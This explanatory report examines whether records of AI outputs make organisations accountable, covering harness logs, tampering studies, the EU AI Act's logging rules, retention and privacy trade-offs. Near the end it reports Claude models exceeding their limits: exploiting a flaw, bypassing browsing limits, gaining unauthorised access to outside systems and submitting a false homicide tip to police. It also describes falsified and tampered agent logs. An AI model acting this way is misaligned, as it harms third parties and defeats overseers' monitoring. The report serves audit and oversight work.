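An AI model can't open a file or run a program by itself. Other software, called a harness, does this and usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found no records that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen frameworks kept no such records, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. A language model made these judgements from the frameworks' code. A second model from another company gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen and also rated none as fully passing. No human annotator checked this particular finding.

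The researchers also added a hash chain to one harness and had that harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time, because it checks whether records were changed after they were written, not whether they were true.

In the main experiment, five harnesses ran models from three companies on fourteen short programming tasks, for a total of 364 runs. Three AI models and a panel of human volunteers then read the logs. The AI readers named the fault the agent was dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But the readers overestimated the share of evidence for their answers that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

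To see whether readers notice tampering, Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and mixed them with the originals.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also rejected two in five genuine logs. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best reader at telling altered logs from genuine ones, but its approval is still weak evidence. If one log in ten were altered, its approval would lower the chance that a log was altered only from 10% to about 6%. Readers might do better with clumsier tampering, because the researchers altered these logs carefully, and newer models might also do better. But even an excellent reader has nothing to compare a single log with, and can only judge whether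 it looks plausible.

Some logs were misleading although nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for example because it contains several action requests, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved log omitted actions the model had requested, with no sign of a gap. Of the 365 unaltered logs in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these were SWE-agent's.

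### What a second record adds

Dai and colleagues found the gaps in SWE-agent's log because they had kept a second log that the harness couldn't change. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Simple software compared the two logs and listed whatever appeared in only one.

In the fairest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 altered logs, but its false alarms are harder to judge because the researchers added to the list of permitted differences after seeing the logs. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs with the original list and one with the extended list.

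The second log needs both the recorded messages and the record of the programs that ran. In one set of runs, the harness gave false information to the model too, so the messages agreed with the false log. The record of programs exposed this in all eleven cases where it happened.

These results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and they depend on whoever keeps the second log being honest. The researchers partly tested that honesty by obtaining the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the runs in the fairest test. Every copy matched the second log exactly.

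An insurer could set up something similar around its assistant. The second log would have recorded the discarded draft that offered to pay, but nothing about the handler, who works outside the harness. The evidence about the approval and Rule 2 would therefore be no better than before.

### Valid records that explain nothing

A log can be complete and unaltered and still be too thin to use. Suppose the reason field for the March letter contains the words "exclusion applies". The field isn't empty and the words may be true, but the claimant can't do much with them. Brandes separates four properties of a decision record that are easy to run together:

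- Conformance means that the record has the required fields, that they contain something, and that they are consistent with each other. Software can check this.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Judging this takes a reader.
- Fidelity means that the record is true, for example that the decision-maker really considered the listed evidence and applied the stated rule. Checking this takes something outside the record.
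- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it has both adequacy and fidelity. A sufficient record can therefore describe a wrong decision, and it can help somebody find the mistake. For example, the insurer's record might cite an exclusion for conditions that began before the policy, but give the policy's start date as 2018 and rely on a medical note about a new injury in 2019. Anyone who compares the dates can see that the exclusion doesn't apply.

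To find out how much software can check, Brandes wrote three synthetic decision records and made 164 variants, each with a single defect. The standard check, which compares a record with a template of required fields, rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required part and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty. Three stricter checks caught the remaining variants, but Brandes had designed the checks and the defects together, so this result doesn't show how well the checks would work on real records. Another record, which falsely presented a divided decision as unanimous, passed every check.

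Brandes also examined 25 real records from 25 online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state their reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and platforms submit these statements to a public database. Of the 25 statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. None named a way to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for this, and platforms have to give that information to the affected user separately.

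Making a field required doesn't ensure that it holds the right information, as two of the statements show. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. In the other, the platform explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. Both would pass a check for empty fields. Brandes also cites a survey in which some practitioners described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, which no template can prevent.

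This is a small body of evidence. One author created the template, the synthetic records and the checks. A language model graded the 25 statements and the same author checked the grades, with no independent human coder. Of those statements, 23 came from a single day. The percentages could easily differ in a larger sample, but the examples still show that a valid record can be uninformative or false.

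### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files, and its audit log is supposed to list the files it used. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product that used the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any record of it in the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this could happen by accident.

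Microsoft classed the flaw as "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. heise's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that a security researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the problem at a conference in August 2024. Some customers' logs may therefore have been wrong for many months. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that, in a test after the fix, the log did list the files Copilot had consulted.

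A hash chain would not have revealed the missing entries, because they could be missing without anyone altering the log. The entries that existed were still good evidence that Copilot had used those files, but for the period before the fix, the lack of an entry was not good evidence that it hadn't used a file. Auditors who hadn't heard about the flaw would not know to allow for this. If the insurer's assistant had a similar fault, the insurer might sincerely but wrongly assure the claimant that the assistant had never opened an old psychiatric file.

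### AI tools that the organisation doesn't know about

A log of the insurer's assistant can't cover a different AI tool. Suppose the handler pasted the medical notes into a personal chatbot account, asked whether the exclusion applied, and then approved the official draft in 40 seconds because the chatbot had agreed with it. Every official entry could be true and unaltered, but the insurer would have no record of the chatbot exchange that decided the matter.

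Use of unapproved AI tools seems to be common. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use them every month. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools, and that workers gave confidential data to public tools. Both figures appear to come from surveys by Ricoh and PagerDuty, which sell technology to employers, so they are rough guides at best. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) describes the same trend and links it to employers' slow progress on training and oversight. None of these figures measures how often an unapproved tool influences a decision about a customer, which an auditor would need to know.

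An auditor can ask handlers about this, but those who hide their AI use from their employer may also hide it from an auditor. The insurer's network records might show a visit to a chatbot's website, though probably not what the handler typed, and the insurer would have no record of AI use on a personal phone. The insurer should therefore tell the claimant only which AI systems its records cover, because it can't honestly say that no other AI played a part.

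Records of approved tools can have gaps too. Anthropic advises companies to set up recording before they give staff access to Claude, because nobody can recover the missing period later. Coverage can also depend on how staff reach the model. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces session records for both products, containing prompts, responses and tool use. The first version leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. A company that has switched on this service could easily assume that it covers all its use of Claude. An auditor should ask for a list of every way staff can reach a model, and check the records for each.

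### Evidence that the provider holds

The organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, describes this problem in companies that connect an outside AI service to their own software. They often log the service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings that shaped a particular result. The software supplier, the cloud company and the model's developer may each have some of the missing information. Without records of versions and changes, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

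In the insurer's case, the provider may know that it updated the model on 10 March, but not that one of the many requests it handled that week led to the refusal of a knee claim. The insurer knows about the claim but not the update. To connect the update to the claim, both companies need to have stored the same identifier for the request.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest a way to do this without opening the provider's whole log. The provider issues a signed reference to an entry in its records, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash of the relevant file. The insurer stores the reference with the letter, and an auditor can later confirm that the two records belong together. The reference protects the entry it points to, but it doesn't show that the provider recorded everything else relevant, such as a change to a safety filter that same morning.

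This division of evidence is inconvenient for the insurer, but it can help the claimant because the insurer can't edit the provider's records. The 708 matching calls in Dai and colleagues' study show that a provider's copies can be used to check a customer's log. The researchers could retrieve those copies because they had each call's identifier. If the provider still has its copy of the March request, an auditor could confirm from it that the medical notes reached the model, without relying on the insurer's word.

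The provider's records are less convincing when they concern its own conduct. If the dispute is about whether an update made the assistant more likely to refuse claims, the provider may have the only record of that update. Zhao's argument then applies to the provider, and the auditor would need a record that the provider didn't write. The insurer could create one by sending the same set of test claims to the assistant every week and keeping the answers. A sudden rise in refusals after 10 March would be evidence of a change, even if the provider's log showed none.

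## What must be recorded, for how long, and at what cost

Most of the evidence an auditor would want exists only if somebody decided to keep it before the dispute began. Europe's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but it probably doesn't cover the insurer's refusal letter. Even for the systems it does cover, the Act doesn't specify most of what a log must contain, and its minimum retention period is six months, while the claimant wrote after eight.

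### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that category. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and credit scoring. Five articles then bear on tracing an output:

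- Article 12 requires the system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
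- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer and the logs under its control. The deployer must also give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer has to tell them.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

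None of these articles contains a general list of what to log. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. These purposes don't include answering a customer, so a log of errors and version changes might serve all three without identifying any document that the system retrieved for a particular person.

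The Act makes one exception, for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The minimum list of records for those systems, quoted in *Article 12 record keeping*, includes the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Similar records for claims software would contain much of the answer to the claimant's first two questions. The Act sets no such minimum for systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers.

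Articles 14 and 26 also don't require a record of what the reviewer looked at before deciding. A provider can build a button that rejects a draft, and the deployer can train its staff to use it, without either having to keep that record.

Only Article 86 is written for the person affected, and it gives them a right to an explanation but no access to the logs. A deployer could write much of that explanation from its procedures manual ("the assistant drafts and a handler decides"). To describe what the system did in a particular case, the deployer would have to reconstruct that case, and the logs required by Article 12 may not be detailed enough.

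The Act sets a longer retention period for documents that describe the system. Under Article 18, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An auditor in the eighth year could therefore have a full description of the system's design but no record of what it did.

### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. For Annex III uses, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 now take effect on 2 December 2027, while AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the EU delayed them mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems,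 argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the same rule covers later units of the same type and model. If a provider launches a CV-screening system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the provider and the employers who use it might never have to meet the logging duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of language-model systems change them often, so there will be disputes about which updates were significant, and settling them will require a good version history.

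Article 86 belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it still formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Somebody who invoked Article 86 today would probably fail, though a court could read it differently.

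### Whether the insurer's assistant is high-risk

The insurance entry in Annex III, point 5(c), covers AI intended for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. It does not cover motor or property insurance. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), a specialist blog post, criticises consultants' guides for often assuming that the entry covers all insurance pricing.

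Claims handling also appears to fall outside this category. The law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* reports that the draft guidelines exclude a system used solely for a separate function such as claims management. The insurer's assistant only drafts letters about claims, so on this reading none of the five articles would apply to it, even after December 2027.

The word "solely" matters because the assistant would be a high-risk system if the insurer also used it to set premiums for health insurance applicants. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

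This is a strange distinction. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats a system that evaluates university applications as high-risk because its output affects whether somebody can study there, but losing £12,000 towards a knee operation could matter just as much. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* sets out four exemptions for listed uses, including one for narrow procedural tasks, but none is available for systems that profile people.

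The insurer pays in pounds, so it may be outside the EU, but the Act could still apply. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, and a letter to a claimant in Dublin could well count as such use.

An insurer outside the high-risk category still has duties under other laws. Data protection law applies to the medical notes wherever they appear, including in logs, and lets the claimant ask for a copy of their personal data. In August 2025 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on insurers' use of AI that isn't high-risk, in which it also expects them to keep records in proportion to the risk. So the insurer has reasons to keep evidence about the letter, but no AI-specific list of what to keep.

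### Standards that could fill in the detail

Technical standards could settle what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is specifically about logging in AI systems, and ISO circulated a draft in 2025. The European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

The European document matters more for a provider in the EU. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. An international standard does not have this effect by itself. Until a harmonised standard exists, each provider has to work out which events are relevant, and two honest providers could log very different events.

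Both standards concern the AI system, so neither would cover the insurer's part of the work. Rules 1 and 2, the list of people with authority to refuse claims and the handler's view of the medical notes belong to the insurer's own software and files.

### Three kinds of American rule

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but some narrower rules get closer to individual outputs.

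Bank regulators' guidance on model risk mostly covers models as a whole rather than their individual outputs. The Federal Reserve's 2011 version, SR 11-7, called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. An examiner can use this documentation to judge whether a credit model is sound, but not to find out what data the model received about a particular borrower at a particular time.

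Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers, to keep copies of the business communications they send and receive for at least three years. It applies to an email whether a person or an AI drafted it. Since the rule was amended in 2022, firms that store records electronically can use a system with a complete time-stamped audit trail, which shows every change and deletion and who made it. The sent email is plainly a record, but it is much less clear whether the prompt, the retrieved documents and the discarded drafts are too.

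The SEC also penalises firms for incomplete records. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after staff discussed business in text messages and personal email that the firm did not preserve. A broker who consults a personal chatbot account about a client creates much the same gap in the firm's records.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, including the data that went into a decision and what came out. They are among the few rules that directly require an organisation to keep the inputs to an individual result.

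California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with new duties on automated decisions. Consumers will be able to ask how the technology reached an output about them and how the business used it. The duties apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A handler who never opened the medical notes would have trouble meeting the second condition. But the regulator removed insurance from the list of covered decisions during drafting, so these duties probably don't cover the refusal letter either.

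| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period | What it would establish about one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system | 6 months | Which data the system used, if the provider chose to log that |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications sent and received | 3 years | What the customer received |
| California employment rules | Inputs and outputs of automated-decision systems | 4 years | Which data went into a decision about a worker |

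None of these rules specifies which records are needed to answer which questions. The biggest gaps are in records of approval and internal policies. An employer in California could keep every input for four years and still be unable to show whether a manager looked at them or which version of its hiring policy was in force.

### Six months, eight months and six years

Suppose the assistant did count as high-risk, the duties were in force, and the insurer sent its letter on 10 March. If the insurer kept the log only for the six-month minimum, it would delete it on 10 September. The claimant's request would arrive on 10 November, two months after the deletion.

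The insurer could not be sure that this was lawful. The retention period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and keeping logs for only six months is hard to defend when people can challenge the decisions for years. In England a claimant generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against UK financial firms, generally accepts cases up to six years after the event, and sometimes later if the customer could not have known about the problem.

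The European Commission's *Article 26* adds two qualifications. Other laws can change the retention period, in particular data protection law, which may require earlier deletion. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so they may well have to keep them longer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* has matching wording for providers.

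Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If an outside hosting company holds the retrieval log, the provider and the insurer might each argue that they weren't responsible for keeping it. A contract should settle who must keep the log before the system goes live.

Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can penalise an infringement for up to five years after it happened, but the minimum retention period for logs is only six months. The Office can order a company to retain whatever the Office needs for an investigation, but the order can't recover logs the company deleted after those six months. The Office's power mainly covers AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. An outside deployer like the insurer stays under national supervision.

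### The case against keeping everything

The insurer could respond by recording everything and keeping it for six years. Storage would not be the main obstacle, at least for text. If the model's full input averages 120 kilobytes, 100,000 letters a year come to 12 gigabytes, or 72 gigabytes after six years. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would then cost $1.44 a month. Scanned medical files at 20 megabytes each would raise that to $240, which is still less than many law firms charge for an hour's work. Other kinds of system produce far more data. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) mention mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes, and warn that logging can slow down systems that must respond in real time.

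The more serious drawback of keeping records is the risk to the privacy of the people in them. Data protection law allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it only as long as they need it (storage limitation). A log of complete prompts contains a second copy of the claimant's medical notes, often in a place where engineers can read it. If the insurer deletes the notes from the claims file at the end of their retention period but forgets the log, it still has a copy.

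Every copy of the records can also be stolen, and attackers can get in through the logging software itself. A flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many programs, put the systems that relied on it at risk. Businesses also worry about exposing their own secrets. One respondent in Chappidi and colleagues' survey feared that leaked records would help competitors, and another feared that a cloud provider might use them for its own purposes. These worries are reasonable, but they are also a convenient excuse for keeping no evidence. Restricting access to the records usually addresses them better than deleting the records.

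### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court may order an organisation to hand over anything it keeps, and may also order it to keep what it would otherwise delete. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would normally delete. The newspaper and other publishers argued that the deleted conversations could contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

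OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The order suspended this erasure for consumer accounts and for many business customers who used its API. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI therefore had to keep deleted conversations, including those about users' health or marriages, for a lawsuit that did not involve those users.

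The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data for accounts the publishers identified. In November, Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

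A promise to delete records therefore holds only until a court decides otherwise. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for no retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve, and that is a strong practical argument for collecting less. But the publishers also had a point, because if a company can delete the only evidence of what its system produced, the people it may have harmed have little chance of proving anything. The later order for a sample of 20 million conversations looks like a better compromise than the first, because that should be plenty for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. However, a sample would not help our claimant, whose case depends on one letter.

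The insurer should expect the same problem on a smaller scale. Once it has reason to expect a lawsuit about the letter, it may have to stop deleting anything relevant. Its software therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for one claim, or the insurer might have to suspend deletion for everybody.

### What record-keeping does to staff

A log that shows whether a handler opened the medical notes can also show how many minutes the handler worked that day. Chappidi and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the reviewability framework, surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation recorded information about the systems automatically, and 47% used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 31% gave legal or regulatory compliance as a reason for keeping records, while 74% mentioned monitoring or improving the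 system itself.

Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and one reported that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. However, 23 respondents said employees had tried to evade or resist the record-keeping. Some described colleagues as depressed or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

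One respondent reported seeing people alter large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. The insurer's log of opened documents could likewise become less reliable once managers use it to judge handlers.

The survey is a rough guide at best. Chappidi and colleagues started with 400 professionals with software development experience, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and relied on them to report whether they had worked with algorithmic systems. The final 100 came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true figure of about 16% to 32%. The 23 respondents reported that evasion happened somewhere in their organisation, not how many employees did it. The survey covered algorithmic systems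 in general, not language models in particular.

Still, 16% of respondents reported problems in their records, such as missing details or too much irrelevant information. In answer to another question, 16% said they had to record things they would rather not. More logging rules would probably increase the share of people who have to record things they would rather not, and might not reduce the share who have problems in their records.

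### Recording less, and what that gives up

The insurer can avoid much of this by keeping different records for different periods. It could keep a small core for each letter for six years: the identifiers and versions of the documents retrieved, the model version, the approver's name, the hash of the approved text, the versions of Rules 1 and 2, and one sentence of reasons. It could delete bulkier and more sensitive material, such as the full model input and any chain of thought, after perhaps 18 months. This would serve our claimant well. Somebody who complained in the third year could still learn which documents the assistant had retrieved and who approved the letter, but nobody could re-run the request or test whether the model relied on the medical notes.

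Storing hashes instead of documents leaves fewer copies of the notes, but if a doctor's correction overwrites the version that the assistant retrieved, the hash shows only that something has changed. Hashes of short entries also give little privacy. A century has only about 36,500 dates of birth, so anyone can calculate a plain hash for each and find the match in well under a second.

Another option is to keep full records only for refusals, because claimants whom the insurer paid in full rarely complain. This greatly reduces the amount of data stored, but an auditor who suspects discrimination needs to compare refused claims with similar ones that the insurer paid. Keeping full records for a random 5% of paid claims would allow some of these comparisons, though the sample might include too few claims from a small minority group.

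Removing names and other personal details causes a related difficulty. Chappidi and colleagues cite the litigation over face recognition by South Wales Police, who deleted the images of people the system did not match. This protected passers-by but made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly. The insurer would face the same choice about whether to log a claimant's religion or ethnicity.

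To protect staff, the insurer could log that a handler opened the notes instead of recording the whole screen, and let auditors see the entry only when a complaint or random check selects that letter. Managers would then lose an early warning about handlers who never open the notes, though random checks would partly replace it. If a handler skips the notes in a fifth of cases, a random check of 20 of their letters has about a 99% chance of including at least one of those cases.

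The hardest trade-off is whether the provider should keep its own copy. If the contract requires the provider to retain nothing, one fewer company stores the medical notes, and an order like the one against OpenAI can't preserve them there. But the provider's copy may be the only record of the model's input that the insurer can't edit. The insurer could ask the provider to keep only a signed hash of each request, with the time and the model version. An auditor could then check the insurer's stored input against the hash, but couldn't use the hash to recover an input the insurer had lost.

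## Whether traceable outputs make an organisation accountable

Suppose the insurer kept everything it should have. In November it can show the claimant which notes the assistant retrieved, who approved the letter and which versions of Rules 1 and 2 applied. It would be natural to conclude that the insurer is accountable for its use of AI, but that conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Someone can establish the data, approval and policy behind an output.
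2. Someone reads that record.
3. The reader can tell whether the conduct was acceptable.
4. The reader can bring about a consequence.

Good record-keeping secures only the first, while accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum to question and judge the insurer.

All four premises must hold for the same letter, so better records can't make up for a lack of readers. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, and its records allow 90% of them to be reconstructed. Someone outside the claims team reads 5% of those files, spots the fault in 80% of the files they read, and gets half of those faults acted on. With these invented figures, 18 of the 1,000 refusals are acted on. Perfect records would raise that to 20, while doubling the share of files read would raise it to 36.

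### Whether anyone can establish the facts

An AI system is in one respect easier to examine than a person, because its sources, instructions and drafts all pass through software that can save them at very little cost. A handler who refused a claim 20 years ago left a letter and perhaps a note in the file, but soon forgot what they had looked at.

But people save what they expect to need. Cobbe and colleagues use "unwitting opacity" for cases where those who build and run a system don't think to record its organisational side, because they don't realise it matters for accountability. The insurer's engineers might log every error message but not who decided to have the assistant draft refusals.

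The argument can still hold when some records are missing, because a forum can count a missing record against whoever should have kept it. That gives the insurer a reason to keep better records, though the claimant still doesn't learn what happened.

### Records that nobody reads

A complaint is the most dependable reason for someone to open a file. After the claimant's letter in November, somebody at the insurer will probably look at the records from March, and an ombudsman may look too if the reply is poor. But many people who lose a small claim never complain, and some errors go unnoticed by anyone they harm.

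Anthropic's recent experience shows that a good record can go unread for a long time. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

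One of the forms was a police tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote as somebody who recalled seeing a person matching the description, although the website gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

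Anthropic found Claude's false tip to the police in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had a record of the tip for over two months, but apparently nobody at either had read it. An auditor who checked only whether the logs were complete and unaltered would have found nothing wrong.

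Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic identified a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

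A person working 1,750 hours a year would need about 88 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. At this scale only software can do most of the reading, and here the software came from the same family of models as those whose conduct was under review. Anthropic regards the behaviour it reported in October as much less severe than the four earlier cases, so its later discovery of the police tip doesn't contradict the search result. The discovery does suggest that a clean result for serious incidents is weak evidence about milder ones.

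People can also read a record without understanding it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

These delays suggest that people are more likely to read the records when something outside the organisation prompts them. Anthropic carried out its first scan after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and noticed the missing transcripts because an outsider was about to receive the material. The insurer could get some of the same effect by having somebody outside the claims team read a fixed number of refusals every week and report to a person who expects the results.

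An organisation can also stop an activity until it can monitor it properly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches Claude bypassing site limits.

### Whether a process record is enough to judge by

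Nobody had to examine Claude Haiku 4.5's internals to see that inventing a witness to a murder was unacceptable. Cobbe and colleagues think that people can judge many automated decisions without examining the model. They argue that problems often originate outside it, for example in an organisation's purpose for using it. If the insurer's standing instructions favoured refusals, studying the model's internals would reveal no fault.

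They also object that explanations of models leave too much work to the people affected. Most claimants want to know what happened to their claim and what part a language model played in it. They have little interest in how the model calculates its next word, and no real choice about whether the insurer uses one.

Other researchers think that a reader who can't examine the model will miss some faults, however good the surrounding records are. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

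A medical example supports this view. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A neural network was more accurate, but it had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided against using it on patients. If a hospital had used it, the records for an asthmatic patient sent home could have shown correct data, a doctor's approval and full compliance with policy.

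*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), makes a broader case for letting auditors examine a model's internals. An auditor with access to a model's weights can search much more efficiently for inputs that make it misbehave than one who can only try inputs and read the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation of how developers built and tested the system, so they don't really oppose process records.

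Which side is right depends largely on the standard the reader applies. Process records are the right evidence for Rules 1 and 2. But if the claimant's religion was in the model's input, neither those records nor the model's written reasoning can establish whether the religion influenced the draft.

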